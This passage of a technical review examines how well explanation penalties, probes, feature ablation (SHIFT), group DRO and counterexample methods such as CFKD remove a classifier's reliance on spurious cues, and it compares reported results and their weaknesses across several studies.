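| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Attention guided, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout guided, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Gradient × input guided, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

Guiding top-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with the rationales, from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement rose only a little for ALTI, from 59.0 to 64.5, and hardly changed for DecompX (58.5 and 58.4). When Ferreira and colleagues calculated agreement layer by layer, only the top layer had improved. One would expect this if the lower layers still mixed information from all the words, as in the invented model, and the top layer merely attended to different positions. ALTI's small rise may reflect a slight change in what the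 model used, but it could also come from the changed attention in the top layer, which ALTI includes in its calculation.

Guiding rollout in the same way achieved almost nothing, even for rollout itself (27.9 and 28.7). Hiding the use of a word from rollout is harder because every layer counts. Ferreira and colleagues had also chosen the training settings by classification performance, which favoured settings where the penalty had little effect. They therefore tried a stricter version,

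$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b ,$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures the disagreement with the rationales, and $b$ is close to the lowest disagreement the model reaches when it trains on nothing else. Guiding top-layer attention under this constraint still left DecompX where it was. Guiding rollout raised every attribution, including DecompX from 58.5 to 76.9, so the model probably did come to rely more on the highlighted words.

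That change lowered the F1 score from 94.4 to 91.1 on test sentences from the same source, and by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points on four collections of reviews from other sources. Guiding the gradient under the constraint lowered scores more. On one collection of full-length film reviews, F1 fell from 91.0 to 75.8 and varied widely between seeds.

The sentences had no planted cue, and a word outside the rationale may still be good evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so this result doesn't show that removing an unwanted cue makes a model worse on new data. Designers can learn more from the experiment about which penalties can change what a model uses than about the benefit of the change.

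Ordinary guidance of top-layer attention, which apparently changed little about the model's reasons, did slightly better on new data. It raised F1 from 91.0 to 93.1 on the full-length film reviews and by less than one point on the other collections. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs doing badly. Across models, agreement with the rationales did not predict F1 on new data, even when Ferreira and colleagues measured both on the same new reviews. A designer therefore can't find the most robust model by choosing the one whose explanations look most human.

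### When behaviour changes and the explanation does not

If guiding attention improves results without changing what the model uses, the gain must have another source. To test this, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, trained BERT and a newer relative, DeBERTa, to classify sentiment, hate speech and stance. One version guided attention towards words that people had highlighted as rationales, and another towards an equal number of random words, from outside the highlights where possible. The random words often helped as much as the human rationales.

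They suspected that guidance of either kind adds noise that makes it harder to memorize the training data. To check, they shuffled the labels, so that models could fit them only by memorizing. The unguided models began to overfit after about 70 to 100 training steps, while the guided ones did not. The loss curves for human and random words looked similar. The useless masks that improved accuracy with CDEP may have worked similarly.

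The human judgement did matter when the unwanted cue was strong. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in a quarter, a half or three quarters of 500 film reviews. In positive reviews they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark, and in negative reviews every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark. The next table shows F1 on test reviews with the opposite punctuation, averaged over three seeds. A score of 0 means the model got essentially every review wrong.

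| Model and share of training reviews with the cue | No guidance | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| BERT, 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, 50% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

These figures are for a squared-error penalty with BERT and an absolute-error penalty with DeBERTa. With one other penalty, random words helped DeBERTa about as much as human rationales when a quarter or half of the reviews had the cue. The random words never included the planted punctuation marks, so they also drew attention away from the cue. The extra benefit of the human rationales in the table must therefore come from marking the right words.

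The human rationales reduced the reliance, but most of it remained. Even in BERT's best case, F1 was 1.00 with the expected punctuation and 0.27 with the opposite punctuation. On reviews with normal punctuation, the rationales sometimes helped a lot. When three quarters of the training reviews had the cue, BERT scored 0.55 without guidance and 0.83 with human rationales.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also explained the models with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by removing words in many combinations. The models' behaviour had clearly changed after guidance, but their SHAP scores did not agree noticeably better with the human rationales. An attribution method that wasn't used for guidance can therefore fail to show a real improvement, so the unchanged DecompX scores of Ferreira and colleagues are weaker evidence than they first appear.

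Part of the problem may be that both studies summarize an attribution with an agreement score that compares highlighted words with all the others. Suppose the planted marks make up 5% of the unhighlighted tokens. If SHAP first ranked them above every highlighted word and later below every one, the score would rise by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer worried about one particular cue should look at the attribution on that cue.

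An attribution score needs a reference value. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, LIME and Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the digit patches after training with the Ross penalty. Training on counterexamples, which doesn't penalize attributions, restored the same accuracy and left both scores slightly higher, at 36.9% for LIME and 14.7% for Grad-CAM. Both methods probably assign the patch some importance even when the network hardly uses it, so the leftover scores are poor evidence of hidden reliance.

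Accuracy had not improved on the skin lesions, so it provides no such reassurance there. The Ross penalty lowered LIME's score on the patch only from 63.6% to 58.9%. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9%, but LIME's score was still 34.7%. These scores can't show how far reliance on the patch fell.

### Information that is present and information that is used

One alternative to attributions is to train a probe to predict the cue from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations still contain information about the cue, but the model may not rely on it, because activations can contain information that never affects the output.

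Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a feature in a model's representations even when that feature was useless for the training task. Their models learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help them decide. After training, they probed the models' sentence representations for the tense of new sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one typical network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

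Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. When the same kind of network started with random representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A pretrained language model represents gender because gender helps to predict ordinary text, so a probe may find gender in any classifier built on such a model, whether or not the classifier uses it.

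Probe results can mislead about reliance in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects between images changed the prediction, although a probe recovered little about the count from those parts. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from them, but swapping them no longer changed the prediction. Most probes are also linear, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may fail because the information is there in a nonlinear form.

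*Amnesic Probing* (2020) gets closer to use by removing the information and measuring the effect on the model's main task. If a linear probe reads the cue along a direction $w$ of length 1, the simplest removal replaces the activation $h$ by

$$\tilde h=h-(w\cdot h)\,w ,$$

which erases everything along that direction. If the output changes, the model was probably using the cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cautions that imperfect removal undermines this conclusion. An unchanged output may mean that the removal missed the part the model uses, and a changed one may mean that it also damaged the core signal.

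### What can survive an ablation

SHIFT uses much the same operation to repair a classifier, so the same doubts apply to it. The cue can survive in the autoencoder's error term, which ablation leaves in place. It can also survive in the remaining features, either because the judge overlooked one or because several features together encode something that none of them shows alone.

The grammar experiments by Marks and colleagues give mixed evidence about the error term. Deleting the errors at the ends of the layers severely disrupted the language model, so they contain information it needs. But ablating only a few latent features destroyed its ability to match verbs to their subjects, even with every error term left in place. For that task, the errors could not produce the behaviour on their own. One could run a similar test on the biographies by training one gender probe on the error term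 alone and another on the remaining features alone. This would show where any leftover gender information is, but not whether the classifier uses it.

The difficulty remains when the features are chosen with a probe, as in the automated benchmark. Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the latent features closest to that direction may not be the ones that produce the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this possibility.

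An ablation can shrink a signal without removing the information in it, so a classifier that barely uses the signal afterward can come to rely on it again when retrained. Suppose the ablation reduces the value representing gender in the activations from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 0.05$. With the old weight of 1, gender now moves the score by only 0.05 in either direction. If gender still predicts every training label, retraining can raise the weight to 20 and restore the original effect.

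In this example, short retraining might not bring the cue back. With plain gradient descent, updates to this weight are a twentieth of their former size, and a given change in the weight has a twentieth of its former effect on the score, so the cue's effect initially grows 400 times more slowly. AdamW, the optimizer that Marks and colleagues used, largely compensates for small gradients, so the slowdown is closer to a factor of 20. They trained the original probe for a single pass through the data. If retraining was equally short, the slowdown may be one reason gender accuracy fell slightly instead of rising. Longer retraining could have a different result unless the ablation left almost nothing of the cue.

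If a designer retrains the language model as well as the probe, the model could build new gender features. The designer should therefore measure the reliance repeatedly during retraining, with the ablation switched on. A model trained with an explanation penalty could likewise relearn the reliance if someone later fine-tunes it on similar data without the penalty.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

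The invented review classifier shows that the available checks can disagree. In the table, "hidden" is the version whose lower layer mixes the punctuation into the word's position, and "removed" is the version with $z=4s$. The probe's input is the average that the top layer computes just before the score, and its accuracy is measured over all four combinations of word and punctuation mark.

| Check | Before the penalty | Hidden | Removed |
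|---|---|---|---|
| Guided attribution: top-layer attention on the mark | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-guided attribution: rollout on the mark | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Probe accuracy for the mark | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Change in $p$ when "dull?" becomes "dull!" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Accuracy on "dull!" and "lovely?" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Changing only the punctuation still raises the hidden version's probability that "dull" is a positive review from 0.02 to 0.88. The training therefore failed completely, although the guided attribution indicates that it fully succeeded.

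Checking the *guided attribution* is useful mainly because it can show that the penalty failed. If the attribution has not moved, as with rollout in Ferreira and colleagues' ordinary training, the penalty has not achieved even its direct aim. A change in the attribution is weak evidence that the model has stopped relying on the unwanted feature. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone can make a model's explanations look acceptable without changing its behaviour on the data.

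*Non-guided attributions* are more informative, especially global ones if the penalty was local. Agreement among several is better evidence than a single one, but they can all miss the same reliance. Friedrich and colleagues also found that different methods sometimes gave opposite explanations of the same network, and one of their Grad-CAM heatmaps did not highlight the patch even though the network clearly relied on it. Non-guided attributions can also miss an improvement, as the punctuation experiment showed.

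A *probe for the cue* is most useful when it fails. If no probe, linear or otherwise, can recover the cue from a layer through which all the information must pass, later layers can't use it either, but in practice one can try only a limited number of probes. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. In the version of the review classifier with the reliance removed, for example, a probe could still recover the punctuation perfectly from the punctuation's own position, which the top layer doesn't use.

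Probing also needs the right data. If every benign image has a patch and no cancerous image does, a probe that has learned to recognize cancer will appear to detect the patch. To distinguish the two, the person training the probe needs benign images without patches or cancerous images with them, and such a dataset has neither.

*Changing the cue alone in the input* measures $R$ directly, without requiring any theory of how the model works. It can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches, they found that two kinds of model with nearly equal worst-group accuracy relied on the patches to different degrees.

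The result holds only for the specific change tested. Swapping the pronouns in a biography leaves other signs of gender in place, and painting over a patch can leave a smear that the model responds to. A cue spread over the whole image may be impossible to change without altering the lesion. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the core signal, since a model that gives the same answer to every image passes it.

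*Accuracy on disambiguating data* measures how often the model gets the right answer when the cue points to the wrong one. Real examples can contain forms of the cue that nobody thought to edit. A model that has stopped using the patch but hasn't learned to use the lesion will also do badly on them. This test comes closest to measuring what the designers want, but it needs enough examples from the rare groups to give a stable figure, and those examples may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the cue.

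A model can be highly accurate on such data and still rely partly on punctuation. If the invented model used $z=4(0.6s+0.4c)$, it would score 100%, classifying both "dull!" and "lovely?" correctly. Yet changing "dull?" to "dull!" would raise the probability of a positive review from 0.02 to 0.31. With a less clearly negative word than "dull", the same change could flip the answer.

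## Whether judging features can replace group labels

Someone who has labelled enough disambiguating examples to test a model could also train on them. Masks and judgements of latent features are therefore most useful when such examples don't exist, or when finding and labelling them takes more work than judging the features.

### What each kind of supervision requires

| Supervision | What a person must know about the cue | What else it requires | Human work |
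|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Its name and how to recognize it | Examples in which the cue and the core signal disagree | One label per example |
| Masks of the cue | Where it is in each example | A cue that doesn't overlap the core signal | One mask per example with the cue, or one rule for all |
| Judgements of latent features | Enough to see that it is irrelevant | An autoencoder that separates it from the core signal | One inspection per shortlisted feature |

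Group labels, masks and latent features can each fail where another works. If one clinic's camera gives its photographs a faint colour cast, a label recording the clinic captures the cue, but there is no region to mask. If every benign lesion has a patch and no cancerous one does, a mask can mark the patch, but group labels add no information beyond the diagnosis. A latent feature could help in both cases if the autoencoder has learned one for the cue.

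Judging latent features takes the fewest decisions. Marks and colleagues inspected 67 features, and a larger collection of biographies would not have required more inspections. But inspecting a feature takes longer than labelling a biography. Suppose that labelling the gender in a biography takes 5 seconds and inspecting a feature takes 5 minutes. The 67 inspections then take as long as 4,020 labels, so they save time on 100,000 biographies but not on 2,000. Someone also has to train the autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues describe as a large one-time effort.

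Some group-based methods also need far fewer group labels than one per training example. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of a trained network, using a small dataset in which the groups have equal weight. Only that dataset needs group labels.

Masks of a visible cue, such as a patch in an image of a lesion, save no work over group labels, because the mask shows whether the patch is present, and that together with the diagnosis determines the group. Software that can draw the masks automatically can also supply the group labels. An annotator who outlines the lesion instead doesn't need to know about the patch, and the outline doesn't record whether there is one.

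### Group labels and the gradient penalty

The method of Sagawa and colleagues, which minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently worst, is called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i ,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. During training, it raises the weight of groups with high losses and lowers the weight of the others.

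Heo and colleagues included group DRO in their experiments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | The ten digits | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 28.1 ± 0.1 | 46.2 ± 1.1 |
| Leaves | Healthy or diseased | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 58.0 ± 4.6 | 68.2 ± 1.4 |
| Skin lesions | Diagnosis and patch | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 58.5 ± 10.7 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |

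The gradient penalty scored higher than group DRO on all three datasets, but Heo and colleagues call the comparison unfair because a mask for each example is richer supervision than a group label.

On the first two datasets, the groups were the classes, so group DRO had no information about the decoy or the background. Those results show that masks add useful information to class labels, but they don't compare masks with group labels. The 28.1% may also be a mistake, because in another table of the same paper, the gradient penalty with a strength of 10 has exactly the same average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and standard deviations.

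Only the skin lesion data provide a real comparison, and the 1.7-point difference there is much smaller than the variation between runs. Heo and colleagues also tuned weight decay only for the gradient penalty, and for the other methods they kept the value that suited ordinary training. That may have hurt group DRO, which works badly when the network can memorize the rare examples.

The two methods also produced quite different models. With ordinary training, accuracy on benign images was about 41 points higher when they had a patch, and the gradient penalty reduced this gap to 32 points. Group DRO reversed it, with 63.2% on images with a patch and 72.4% on images without one. Group DRO may have removed more of the reliance, but its accuracy on the patched images was 33 points below that of ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points between runs. The gap is also an imperfect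 measure of reliance. Heo and colleagues suggest that the patched images may be easier to classify because they consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale. Painting over the patches would have given a clearer answer, but they did this only for models trained with perturbations.

### Features chosen by people and features chosen with labels

The best evidence that judgements can replace labels comes from SHIFT, in which a person picks out irrelevant latent features and software ablates them. Ablating the 55 features that Marks and colleagues had judged irrelevant gave 88.5% accuracy in classifying professions overall and 76.0% in the worst group. Ablating the 55 features on the same shortlist that contributed most to detecting gender in labelled, balanced biographies gave the same overall accuracy, but 62.9% in the worst group.

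The label-based version, called a skyline, is not an upper limit on performance, because it used the labels to rank features only by their effect on gender, not by what they contributed to recognizing the profession. For example, ablating feature A might lower gender accuracy by 10 points and profession accuracy by 8, while ablating feature B might lower gender accuracy by 6 points and raise profession accuracy by 5. If only one feature can be removed, the ranking selects A. A person who sees that A responds to nursing vocabulary and B to pronouns would remove B and get the better classifier.

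The number of features ablated in the skyline, 55, also came from the human judgements. A number chosen using labels, such as 45 or 60, might have worked better. Any two sets of 55 features from a list of 67 share at least 43, so the human and label-based choices could differ on at most 12 features. The 62.9% may also be a mistake, because it doesn't fit the skyline's other two accuracies.

Finding a real upper limit for this shortlist would require choosing the features that give the highest worst-group accuracy on labelled biographies. That selection would do at least as well on those biographies as the human selection, which is one of the candidates. There are about $10^{20}$ possible selections, too many to try, but software that adds or removes one feature at a time would probably get close to the best one.

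But a designer with balanced labels could train the classifier on the balanced biographies instead of ablating anything. In this experiment, SHIFT without those labels had a worst-group accuracy about 3 points lower than that approach, or 16 points lower without its retraining step. That is a good result for data in which gender predicted every label, although it comes from one small model and a very obvious cue.

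### Labels used to choose the settings

A method that trains without disambiguating data can still depend on such data to choose its settings. For Decoy-MNIST, Heo and colleagues chose the penalty strength, perturbation size and weight decay using validation images whose decoys pointed to the wrong digit.

These choices made a large difference. For six strengths of the gradient penalty between 5 and 1,000, worst-group accuracy ranged from 21.5% to 36.2%. The 46.2% in the main comparison is higher, presumably because it also reflects the tuned weight decay. If the validation images had contained the same decoys as the training images, a network that used only the decoy could have classified them all correctly. A strong penalty would then have had no advantage in the search, as happened when Ferreira and colleagues chose settings by ordinary classification performance.

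Several other results also depend on such data. Yang trained on bird photographs without disambiguating examples but chose the settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds. The fast version of the automated SHIFT benchmark used gender labels to choose the features, as did Muhamed and colleagues and Gadgil and colleagues. The dependence is less obvious for the probe trained on biographies without gendered words, which was about 7 points more accurate with activations from an early layer than with those from the layer Marks and colleagues used. Someone without balanced biographies could delete the same words but would not know which layer to choose.

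The original SHIFT result is good evidence that judging features can replace group labels, because Marks and colleagues did not tune the training settings to improve SHIFT's performance and used no gender labels to select the features. The early results of Ross and colleagues also mostly support this, because their rule for setting the penalty's strength compares two terms of the training loss. They knew the rule worked because they had looked at test accuracy, but anyone who adopts it unchanged needs no disambiguating data.

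When a cue has a location, masks can be used to make the missing validation examples. Heo and colleagues needed only masks and class labels for their leaf test, in which they replaced every background with the average colour of the training images. A designer could prepare validation images in the same way. In the skin-lesion set, where every benign image has a patch, she could paste patches onto cancerous images and paint over those on benign ones. The diagnoses stay the same, so the edited images are labelled disambiguating examples, and she can use them to choose the penalty's strength. This doesn't work for a colour cast or a writing style, which have no region to cut out.

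### Judging generated counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, ask for another kind of judgement. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), starts with a trained classifier and a generative image model. For each training image, the software looks for a small, realistic edit that makes the classifier change its answer. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the original with the edited image and decides whether the edit changed the feature that should determine the label. If it did, the edited image gets the new label, and otherwise it keeps the old one. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats. (The paper's pseudocode adds only the images that keep their old label.)

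For example, suppose a classifier should recognize blond hair, and almost all the blond people in its training data are women. When the software edits a photograph of a blond woman until the classifier labels it "not blond", the result may be a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the image keeps its label and adds an example to the nearly empty group of blond men. The teacher only needs to recognize blond hair, and nobody has to suspect beforehand that gender matters. The older method of counterexamples requires someone to mark the irrelevant region first.

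The method can also deal with cues that a mask can't isolate. In one dataset, from tests of whether chemicals harm rat ovaries, a classifier has to tell growing follicles from primordial ones. It should use the structure of the cell layers around the egg, but growing follicles are usually larger, so it can use size instead. A mask can't mark size separately from the follicle itself. But a biologist can look at an image edited to shrink the follicle without changing its cell layers, and decide that its class is the same.

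Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with group-based methods and with two explanation-based ones. P-ClArC removes a direction that represents the cue from the network's activations, and RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to such a direction. The next table shows the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent.

| Dataset, with its core signal and cue | Original classifier | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
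|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: foreground or background brightness | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Faces: smile or copyright tag | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Faces: blond hair or gender | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue: cancer or hospital | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles: cell layers or size | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

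CFKD had the highest average on every dataset except the tissue images, where RR-ClArC was 2.6 points ahead. But these averages can hide poor results in some groups. An average of 78.7% could mean 78.7% in every group, or 100% in two groups and 57.4% in the others.

On the first four datasets, each method had 1,000 images, and the correlation between the cue and the label was 0.96. If this is the ordinary correlation coefficient and both attributes are evenly split, only about 20 of those images are exceptions. The follicle dataset has 272 exceptions among 1,507 images, and group DRO came within 5 points of CFKD on it. This is consistent with group labels being more useful when there are more exceptions, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

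Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because all the baselines received perfect group labels. But CFKD also had an advantage. In most of the experiments, including those in the table, the teacher was a second neural network, trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. CFKD therefore benefited, through the teacher's judgments, from data that the baselines never received. A person can tell a smile from a copyright tag without such a dataset, so using a network in place of a person is reasonable for the face images. It is less clear that people would judge edited tissue images as reliably.

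They tested a human teacher only on the artificial squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. One round with this teacher clearly improved the classifier, though less than one round with the neural network as teacher. A teacher that checked whether the edit fell mostly inside a mask of the core signal also worked. Random verdicts reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the judgements and not just from more images.

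CFKD still worked on the squares and the smiling faces when the cue agreed with the label in every image. DFR and RR-ClArC could not run in that setting. However, Ross and colleagues had already trained networks to ignore cues that predicted every label, and SHIFT was designed for the same situation, so Bender and colleagues' claim that no existing method can handle it is too strong.

CFKD can also choose the final model without balanced data. For each round, the software edits validation images and records the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. A high share suggests that the classifier now responds to the core signal. However, the share could also be high when the classifier still uses the cue, if the software rarely finds edits that involve the cue.

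CFKD's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the editing software. With the chosen editing method, accuracy on the tissue images was 78.7%. Of three other methods, one left accuracy at 55.3% and the others lowered it to 50.8% and 48.4%. CFKD's advantage over DFR also depends on the starting network. It was 6.8 points when the tissue classifier was trained from scratch, but only 1.6 to 2.3 points when the classifier used a large network pretrained on pathology images.

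CFKD also doesn't save much human work. A person would have to judge up to 1,000 pairs of images in each round. Bender and colleagues consider human feedback on thousands of images impractical. Labeling the same 1,000 images by group would take about as long, but only someone who knew the cue could do it.

### When a few disambiguating examples are worth more

If the training data contain enough exceptions, software can sometimes find them without group labels or human judgements. In *Let Samples Speak* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues average an ordinarily trained network's internal representations for each class. An example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own probably has the unusual value of the cue, as a waterbird on land might. They then compute a new average for each class, giving equal weight to the exceptions and the remaining examples, so that the cue should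 affect it much less. Finally, they rescale the representations to bring them closer to the new averages and train a new final classifier.

In the simplified model that Li and colleagues analyse, the cue agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of examples and is $B$ times as strong as the core signal. The exceptions are separable if

$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1 .$$

The cue only has to be about 1.05 times as strong as the core signal when it agrees with 95% of the labels, but about 2.2 times as strong when it agrees with 60%. When it agrees with every label, the method can't help because there are no exceptions to find.

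Across two image and two text datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 61.2% with ordinary training and 82.0% with this method. Group DRO and DFR, which use group labels, averaged 82.0% and 81.5%. This method tied with group DRO only because it led by more than 9 points on one dataset of online comments. On the other three, group DRO averaged 86.0% and this method 82.8%. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy was 31.2% with ordinary training, 70.2% with this method and 74.5% with group DRO. Group labels therefore still helped on most of the datasets, but this method provided most of their benefit without anyone having to name the cue.

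This narrows the case for masks and feature judgements. When the data has many exceptions and the cue is strong, a designer should probably try an automatic method first, or label a small set and use DFR. Human judgement is more useful when there are no exceptions, or when the cue is too weak for software to separate the exceptions from the other examples. A judgement can then be enough for training if the person recognizes the cue, can isolate it in the input or in a latent feature, and the settings can be tuned without real exceptions.

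When only a few exceptions exist, it may be better to keep them for validation than to train on them. With roughly 20 exceptions, by the estimate above, DFR gained only 1 point on the squares but almost 17 on the tissue images, so their value for training is hard to predict. It is easier to calculate how well they detect a badly chosen setting. On ten photographs of cancerous lesions with patches, a model that uses only the patch gets all ten wrong. A model that classifies lesions correctly 80% of the time would get fewer than four right less than once in a thousand tests. Ten photographs are therefore enough to reject a penalty that is far too weak.

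Detecting smaller differences in accuracy takes many more photographs. With 100, an accuracy of 70% or 75% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so reliably telling a 70% model from a 75% model takes several hundred. Many of the methods compared on skin lesions also differ by roughly five points.

Edited images can replace real exceptions when choosing settings, but they are less suitable for the final evaluation because they repeat any mistake in the original judgement. Suppose someone masks the metal token on chest X-rays, trains with a penalty, and then tests the model by removing the token. The model might pass and still recognize the hospital, since Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were enough to identify it. Testing on X-rays of sick patients from the low-risk hospital and healthy patients from the high-risk hospital would reveal the problem, even if nobody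 had noticed the other signs of the hospital. Judging latent features poses the same difficulty, because a test built from the features a judge noticed would omit any she overlooked.
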